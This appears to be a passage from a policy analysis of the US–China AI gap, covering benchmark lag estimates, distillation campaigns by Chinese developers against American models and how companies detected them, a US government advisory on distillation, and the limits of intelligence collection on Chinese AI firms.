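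Lutnick's summary went beyond the scores, but the scores themselves are harder to dismiss. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than its American equivalent, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world, and that no publicly known attack could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. An office that only wanted to flatter American companies would have left these findings out. British security figures are similar, although Britain is an ally that tests models together with CAISI, so its results aren't a fully independent check. Because the weights are public, a Chinese university could rerun seven of the nine benchmarks and publish any errors it found.

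The cost comparison is weaker. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it. Critics quoted by a Russian news site called CAISI's method convenient. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which models count as similar. UK AISI matched V4 with Opus 4.5 on its short security tasks, and where both models always succeeded, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Both institutes used advertised prices, which a company may set low to win customers, so neither comparison shows what DeepSeek spends to run V4.

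### How far behind?

CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with a lag of about two months, which it inferred from the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek itself estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model trailed the best closed models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", which is about two to five months less than CAISI's estimate.

Epoch AI, whose chip estimates appear in the previous section, has a longer record. Its index also uses item response theory, but it gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty, so that tests that better separate strong models from weak ones count for more. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better. From 2023 to the end of 2025 the lag averaged seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. In December 2025 no Chinese model had yet passed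 OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months. The lag then shortened. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models, nearly all Chinese, an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim mainly on rankings by Arena, a site that rates models by popular vote. Arena ranked Kimi K3 first for building web pages and above Opus 4.8 for text. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had narrowed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

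The White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States must not slow its developers with heavy regulation, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, said investors might have to rethink their assumptions if businesses switched to free Chinese models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, called Kimi K3 "a very good model" and said that distillation could not explain its performance.

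How far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier depended on the measure. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put the lag at about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, and at four to five months based on an unofficial estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index. More than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

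Kimi K3 did better on the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. The government test a week later covered one of those three areas, with the poor results described above.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, replied to Axios in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was at least four months and probably six. Mowshowitz also noted that Kimi K3's estimated score fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models in Epoch AI's index. If so, its strength was probably no surprise to anyone following the trend.

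| Source of estimate | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model each day, 2023–2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by its developer's account | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
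| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3, overall judgment | At least 4, probably 6 |

Most estimates of China's lag fall between four and eight months. The low figures tend to come from measures that favour everyday usefulness, and from the days just after a Chinese release, because the lag then grows by a day every day until the next Chinese model appears. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem and is probably the best single estimate of China's usual lag.

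Percentage gaps are less useful because their size depends largely on how hard the test is. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. But V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one of the mathematics tests that CAISI used and scored less than half as much on the security puzzles.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that evaluations have consistently put China months behind over the past year. Americans still feel that China is about to catch up, and Qian argues that they keep finding other reasons for alarm, such as its electricity supply or its engineers. Qian attributes this more to psychology than to capability. That may be a little unfair to the people who are worried, since a four-month lag is short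 if the stronger side is considering a six-month pause.

### Looking forward instead of back

All of these estimates measure past lags. A government preparing its defences needs to know how long China will take to match America's best current model, and that time can be quite different from the past lag. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but cautions that its figures don't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in security skills that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

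scaling01 did make a prediction. Extending the Chinese trend line on Epoch AI's index gives a model equal to Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. This depends on a straight line and on a converted score for Mythos Preview, so it is only a rough guide. It does show how a backward lag of five months and a forward lag of eleven can both be true when the leader has just made a jump.

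Unreleased models complicate the comparison between American and Chinese AI. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from late February, six weeks before it was announced. CAISI's chart for V4 included only publicly released models, so it may have understated the American lead. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's comparison also included Mythos Preview, which scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Chinese developers may also have better models than the ones they release, but no American agency has said whether it has tested any unreleased Chinese models.

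### Since August 2026

Neither institute appears to have published a test of a newer Chinese model since the two updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, though several have come out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that month. In September DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its new small model had solved 74.2 per cent of Deep-SWE, a software benchmark, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported a new record for open-weight models on security tasks. DeepSeek chose these benchmarks itself, and when CAISI last checked such choices, it found a longer lag than DeepSeek had reported.

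In October, Moonshot said it had removed security-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to avoid releasing weights that advanced the frontier of hacking ability. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal test, and a version without the restrictions scored 90.5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A government tester could check the score and also measure how much extra training it takes to restore the missing skill, a figure Moonshot has less reason to publicise.

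Speed is part of the problem. In a 2026 report, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major release. CAISI took 36 days to assess Kimi K2 Thinking and 22 to assess GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 in seven days, but only by running a few tests in one subject. Three days would be enough to run a set of automatic benchmarks, but probably not to adapt the agent to an unfamiliar model. Critics think CAISI already does too little of this adaptation.

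These tests also depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review to release frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. CAISI could then still download and test Chinese models, but they would no longer be China's best. It would therefore overestimate China's lag, and could not detect the error from the scores.

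## What AI companies see when foreign developers use their models

Chinese developers choose what to publish and which models to release, but they have less control over the traces they leave on American servers. To distil an American model, a developer has to send it questions. The company that runs the model keeps records of the accounts involved, how they paid, where they connected from and what they asked. Intelligence agencies don't hold these records. They might intercept some of the traffic, but it is normally encrypted, and only the company can compare one account with millions of others.

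The records can show a developer's plans as well as what it took. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic noticed MiniMax collecting answers from its Claude models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic then launched a new Claude model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An analyst with those records would have known that MiniMax had a model on the way, that it cared most about coding and using software tools, and that it followed Anthropic's releases closely. Papers and benchmark tests usually show such things only after a release.

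A company can't see how an answer is used after sending it. Anthropic may know that someone collected a million answers without knowing whether anyone trained a model on them. A developer can also get answers without an account by buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, called this route more elusive than direct campaigns.

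### From unusual traffic to a company's name

Companies often can't identify a distiller by volume alone. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant could reach in days. Anthropic therefore looked for similarities among accounts. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation.

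The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. That is good evidence of a single operator, but the operator could be a reseller or a university, so investigators also need evidence linking it to a company. Anthropic used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap.

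Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. The roadmap is a useful check because it came from MiniMax rather than Anthropic's own data. A researcher's name is weaker evidence by itself because employees use AI tools for ordinary work, though that work doesn't require synchronised accounts.

AI companies can identify foreign developers with more certainty than they can count those developers' requests. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Investigators would overcount if they attributed all of these requests to one developer, and Anthropic did not explain how it separated distillation from the other traffic.

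Undetected campaigns cause the opposite error. Toner (2026) of CSET told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that American companies had had "mixed success" against misuse in general and had to weigh preventing it against keeping their products easy to access.

### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's complaint is the oldest. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, White House adviser David Sacks said that OpenAI had evidence of distillation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). OpenAI began raising the matter privately at about the same time, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

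On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to Just Security, it told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. Google also described an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare noted.

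Anthropic's post of 23 February gave more detail, including a split by company:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent.

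The numbers then grew quickly. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered distillation alongside cyberattacks, fraud and other abuses. ThePrint reported that by then Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

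At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, so the traffic was plainly automated. The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. They also don't prove that distillation increased, because Anthropic was getting better at detecting it.

The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September looked quite different. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators wanted "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI keeps hidden. They did not break into any database. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests using one technique, from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users.

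OpenAI linked a core group of users to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that all the users belonged together. The campaign is unlikely to have helped Moonshot train Kimi K3, a possibility that Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* raised. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, about two weeks after the first activity and eight days before the peak. If Moonshot used the data, it was more likely for a later model.

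### Is that a lot of data?

The companies count exchanges, but developers measure training text in tokens. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek first trained V3. The comparison with V3 is only for scale, since most of the exchanges went to other companies.

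| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of V3's first training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 2% |

The average is a guess. Long coding sessions could raise it to 20,000 tokens, which would multiply every share by ten, and short questions could lower it by the same factor.

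These campaigns could make a difference despite the relatively small amount of text involved, because developers train models in stages. In the first, a model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict the next one, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then use far fewer, carefully chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and work through long problems. Training V3 to follow instructions took only about 0.2 per cent of the chip time.

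Researchers have obtained large gains from small sets of distilled answers. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them, producing 10,750 examples for further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. The team reported that a model trained this way beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, on a competition mathematics exam. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to teach much smaller models to reason.

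By that standard, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were a substantial collection, about fourteen times the size of the Shanghai set. Even the 16,000 requests that OpenAI saw over two days could have produced more than the Shanghai set, if most of them succeeded.

Token counts also understate the importance of some uses of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards the better attempts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek was using Claude as the grader. A grade may be only a few tokens long, yet it affects what the model being trained learns from an entire attempt.

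However, the Shanghai experiment worked because Alibaba had already trained a strong model. Ten thousand answers from o1 would have been nearly useless without a model to train on them. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. So a tiny share of the training text can matter a great deal, but a company can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they mattered for a particular model.

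### The September advisory

US agencies have nevertheless relied partly on volume to judge how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, citing the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns.

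The amount of data can't support that conclusion, because ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek first trained V3. The sophistication of the collection systems is better evidence. The agencies describe systems that choose among several routes to American models, switch when a provider blocks one, and check whether the answers are still good. Companies probably wouldn't build such systems for data they didn't value. But they might well build them for data that was only a useful supplement, and the agencies did not compare models trained with and without the distilled data.

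The agencies also did not say which findings came from American companies and which from intelligence. Some match what the American companies had already published. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours among the advisory's details, which Anthropic had included in its February post. By the end of June, Anthropic had accused four of the six companies. To the extent that the agencies were passing on company reports, the advisory doesn't independently confirm them.

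Other details would be hard to get from a provider's logs. Anthropic can see requests arriving by different routes, but it probably can't see the software that chooses the cheapest one. The agencies could have learned about that software from secret collection, a former employee or published code, and readers can't tell which.

The dates raise a more serious problem. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. Their list includes the American models below, which appear beside the dates of DeepSeek's own releases:

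| Date | American model on the list | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

DeepSeek could not have drawn on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, because Anthropic released it on 29 September. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in the first week of August, which is a stretch to call mid-2025. When DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1, none of the Claude models on the list was public. Of the twelve models listed, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and probably "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini, for those releases. The list doesn't include o1, the model that R1 was competing with.

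The most charitable explanation is that the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families, including V3.2, and wrote "mid-2025" instead of "late 2025". The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. The agencies say the company distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Here too, they may have meant later versions of M2.

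These mistakes don't clear the companies, since Anthropic's evidence against DeepSeek and MiniMax doesn't depend on them. But they suggest that nobody checked the release dates of the models on the list, which is a reason for caution about the claims that outsiders can't check. They matter most for DeepSeek, because most of the American models on the list came out too late to have contributed to the models that surprised Washington in January 2025.

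The advisory also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it left out the "true cost" of the distilled data. DeepSeek never presented that figure as the full cost, and buying answers is cheap. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for text generated by its mid-priced Sonnet models. At that price, all 32 billion tokens in the February disclosure would have cost $480,000, and DeepSeek's share about $4,500.

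The agencies gave no figure for how much DeepSeek took from OpenAI's models before it released V3, and that amount could have been much larger. They may also have been thinking of what American companies spent to develop the capabilities. It is fair to complain about who paid for the research, but that is different from saying that DeepSeek misstated its costs.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns "likely" took place with the Chinese government's knowledge. US intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but CISA is not bound by that scale, and the agencies stated no level of confidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that saying the government knew of the campaigns is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

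The judgment may even be too weak to be of much use. Reuters reported that US Commerce Department officials complained about distillation to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, so Beijing had certainly heard of the allegations by September. The judgment would be informative only if it meant that Chinese officials knew in 2024 or 2025.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, for example in a manufacturing policy that eight agencies published in January 2026. None of the government documents told companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. The developers would have had less need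 to ask if they had been acting on clear orders.

One of the agencies' recommendations was that American companies quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. This would help intelligence because, unlike a ban, it would keep the suspects' traffic coming in as evidence. But as The Next Web objects, some of the suspects will be ordinary customers, who will get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

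### China's replies, and how much distillation explains

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and that Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. In a statement that CSET translated, China's commerce ministry said the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard.

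The ministry is right that the public evidence is thin. None of the American companies has published the account records behind its claims, partly because the records contain customers' data and would help distillers avoid detection. Outsiders therefore have to trust companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

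But Reuters found some evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then training smaller Qwen models on it. Account records can show that someone collected answers, while papers like this one confirm that a company trained models on them. These papers cover smaller models and openly described projects, not the secret campaigns that Anthropic alleges.

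The ministry's other main argument is that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is unconvincing, because most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind, and MiniMax reportedly needed only a day to start collecting answers from a new Claude model.

The charge of a double standard is stronger. American companies trained their models on books and web pages without asking the owners, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This helps explain why the American companies' complaint gets little sympathy in Beijing, though it doesn't make the Chinese companies' conduct acceptable.

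Chinese officials have been more flexible in private. In Chengdu they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who described the meetings to Reuters. They made no firm commitments. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also called distillation standard practice in response to the Alibaba accusation, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That argument is a good defence of the technique, but not of using thousands of false accounts to get around a supplier's terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table", according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, and China warned of countermeasures.

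The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view fits the public evidence better. DeepSeek's published methods for V3 show that engineering contributed. Distillation also doesn't remove the need for chips, and Anthropic says that distilling at scale requires advanced ones. Anthropic claims only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This is a weaker claim than the agencies made, although Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of any company.

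Better defences could provide a rough test of whether Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers harvested from its models by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If Chinese developers do rely mainly on distillation, losing that much data should slow their next generation of models.

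The test may already have failed, however, because developers can switch to another supplier. The same article cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on its answers to train their latest models. American companies would all have to tighten their defences at about the same time for anyone to learn much from how Chinese models performed afterwards.

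## Secret collection and its limits

Readers of the September advisory could not tell which parts, if any, came from secret collection, and the same is true for outsiders reading almost anything in this area. No government appears to have published an intercepted message from inside a foreign AI laboratory or admitted to having a source there. The public record consists of officials' general remarks, press reports citing unnamed people, and leaked documents about older targets.

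### What officials have admitted

On 8 September 2026, the day the advisory came out, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis told a conference in Washington that the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China. He called Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets. He reasoned that valuable information about these technologies lies in the private sector, or in China's closest equivalent, according to Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american*, a Romanian summary of The New York Times' report.

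In April, Ellis had said that the CIA had doubled its technology-related foreign intelligence reporting, as Defense One reported. Ellis gave no starting figure, and the reports cover foreign technology in general, so the increase may include little about AI developers. The Boston Globe's *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge the CIA* (2023), a reprinted New York Times investigation, found that the CIA's spending on China had doubled since the start of the Biden administration and that the United States had sharply stepped up its spying on Chinese companies. (Daily Caller's *China's Main Intel Agency Has Reportedly Developed An AI System* (2023) turned this into a doubling of the whole agency's funding.)

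These statements show that the United States is trying to collect secrets from Chinese AI companies, but not that it has succeeded. Any account of what such collection contributes is mostly inferred from how each method works and from older cases.

### What secret sources could add

The best-documented form of interception takes place under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. A special federal court approves the programme for a year at a time. Agencies then choose foreigners outside the United States, and American communications companies must hand over those people's messages. The programme covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), and the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily briefing relies on it.

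An engineer in Hangzhou probably discusses work on WeChat or Feishu, which Chinese companies run, so the programme probably reaches the people around Chinese developers more easily than the developers themselves. A chip broker in Singapore or a data-centre manager in Malaysia may well use an American email service, and their messages could show where smuggled servers ended up. Interception may help most in assessing chip holdings.

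Cyber access means breaking into a developer's systems. An intruder could find test scores for an unreleased model, a list of the company's chips, or the model's weights, which a government laboratory could test like any open-weight model. The closest public precedent is the NSA's operation against Huawei, which The New York Times and Der Spiegel described in 2014 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The NSA got into servers at Huawei's headquarters and monitored its executives' communications. One aim was to find out whether Huawei had links to the PLA, but the leaked documents did not contain an answer. Officials now want to know the same thing about DeepSeek.

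Human sources are the most likely way to learn about intentions and about dealings that nobody wrote down. Someone in China's industry ministry could know whether officials were aware of distillation in 2024, a point the September advisory left vague. Someone at a developer could explain whether an official's "encouragement" to use Huawei chips was advice or an order. The documented recruiting effort, however, is aimed at soldiers rather than engineers. ORCA's *The Intelligence Front in the US-China Competition* describes a CIA video in Mandarin that shows a disillusioned officer deciding to contact American intelligence.

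### Why it is hard

Few people hold the valuable knowledge. Exovera counted 139 researchers at DeepSeek, and presumably only some of them know a whole training method. An intelligence agency therefore has to reach particular individuals, and the Chinese state can watch a group that small. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, where American intelligence officers could approach them most easily.

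What these people know also goes out of date. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar bureau, passed documents to the CIA from 1979 to 1985, and they stayed useful for years because air forces fly the same radars for decades. Knowledge of AI capabilities goes out of date much faster. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cybersecurity double roughly every five months. At that rate, they will have doubled twice if a report takes ten months to get from a source to a decision-maker. Knowledge of a company's owners, suppliers or promises to the state should last longer, which is a reason to use scarce sources on those subjects and leave testers to assess the capabilities of models whose weights are public.

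Running agents in China has become very difficult. The Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, asked contractors for an AI system that would build instant files on people in Beijing's embassy district from cameras, number plates and phone data. According to The Boston Globe, it now has one that tracks American spies. China had already killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, The New York Times reported in 2017. *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing out*, a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, repeats the ministry's claim of a "fatal blow" to the CIA's networks in recent years. The ministry would claim this whether or not it was true, but Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, concedes much of it. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), he said that Cold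 War methods of running human sources were getting much harder to use, partly because of surveillance technology. Meetings in third countries are safer, and Chinese engineers who rent chips in South-East Asia travel there.

If a source does hand over a chart from a training run, an analyst needs technical knowledge to interpret it. Such a chart usually shows the "loss", which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Two companies' losses are not directly comparable, because they depend on the training text and on how each company splits words into tokens. The agencies are short of people with this kind of knowledge. David Cohen, then the CIA's deputy director, said in 2023 that the agencies had been counting tanks for longer than they had focused sharply on AI algorithms. Ellis wants a more technical workforce and says the agency is taking on its largest class of operations officers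 in 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. Operations officers recruit sources, however, so the agency also needs other people who can understand what those sources provide.

Pay and security rules both make such people hard to hire. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* found that current practices keep out many qualified candidates who have lived in China. These candidates are among the most likely to be able to read a Chinese engineer's notes, but Chinese intelligence has also had more chances to recruit them.

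### The legal limits

Intercepting a foreigner's messages also collects any correspondence with Americans. This is likely to happen often when the targets are Chinese AI researchers, since many have spent time at American institutions and presumably still know people there. Under Section 702, FBI agents can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant, and critics in both parties want to require one. Commercial databases raise a similar problem because they also contain information about Americans, which the agencies must handle carefully.

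Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The top Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden insists on major reforms first. If neither side prevails by March, the agencies could lose a major source of information about middlemen in the chip trade because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

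American rules also limit the purpose of collection. In its Chinese-language reply to Ellis's speech, China's commerce ministry cited a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order. Both forbid the agencies to collect foreign trade secrets in order to give American companies a competitive advantage. The ministry did not mention that the 2014 directive permits collecting trade secrets to protect national security. Both documents concern signals intelligence, so they would not cover a CIA officer who recruits an engineer.

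Still, the complaint has some merit. When Ellis set out the agency's priorities in 2025, Axios described the main one as helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI and chips. The agencies are allowed to find out how good DeepSeek's next model is, but not to intercept its training method so that OpenAI can sell a better product. A decisive advantage in AI is hard to separate from a commercial one, so officials who describe the goal in those terms make the rule look weaker than it is.

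### Secrets that the best judges never see

Classification keeps findings from many of the people who could spot mistakes in them. The public September advisory contained dates that almost any engineer at Anthropic would have known were wrong. If a classified report contained a similar error, far fewer people able to notice it would see the report.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo to the incoming administration, that secret collection was lacking on many economic and technological issues. It added that companies and independent researchers were ahead of the agencies on a growing number of these issues, including Chinese chip production. It wanted the agencies to keep a library of the best outside work for the president and other officials. The library would give officials outside knowledge,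 but outside specialists could check the secret reports only if the agencies gave more of them security clearances or declassified more findings.

### What the agencies have been told to collect

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It gave officials 90 days to review the government's list of intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help the agencies identify foreign threats to the American AI industry. The emphasis was more on who was trying to steal from American companies than on how good foreign developers were. The deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum, and on 23 January he ordered a review of everything done under that order. Any results of the priorities review remain secret.

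The January 2025 memo said that most collection and analysis still went to traditional security threats, and asked for some technology topics to move into the top two tiers of the priorities list. In an interview with The Washington Times (2025) published that July, a week after the AI Action Plan, Ellis acknowledged that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough. New leaders have an obvious interest in criticising their predecessors, but The New York Times' report on increased spending, published under the previous leadership, also quoted a former CIA analyst, Peter Mattis, who said that the agencies struggled with "broad-based awareness" of China's technology.

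The most detailed public proposal is Recommendation 5 of IFP's 2026 report. It has three main parts:

- The NSA, CIA and FBI would direct collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leads, the laboratories' computer systems, the firms that service those systems, and semiconductor companies. Their staff would work in one place, under common leadership and on shared computer systems.
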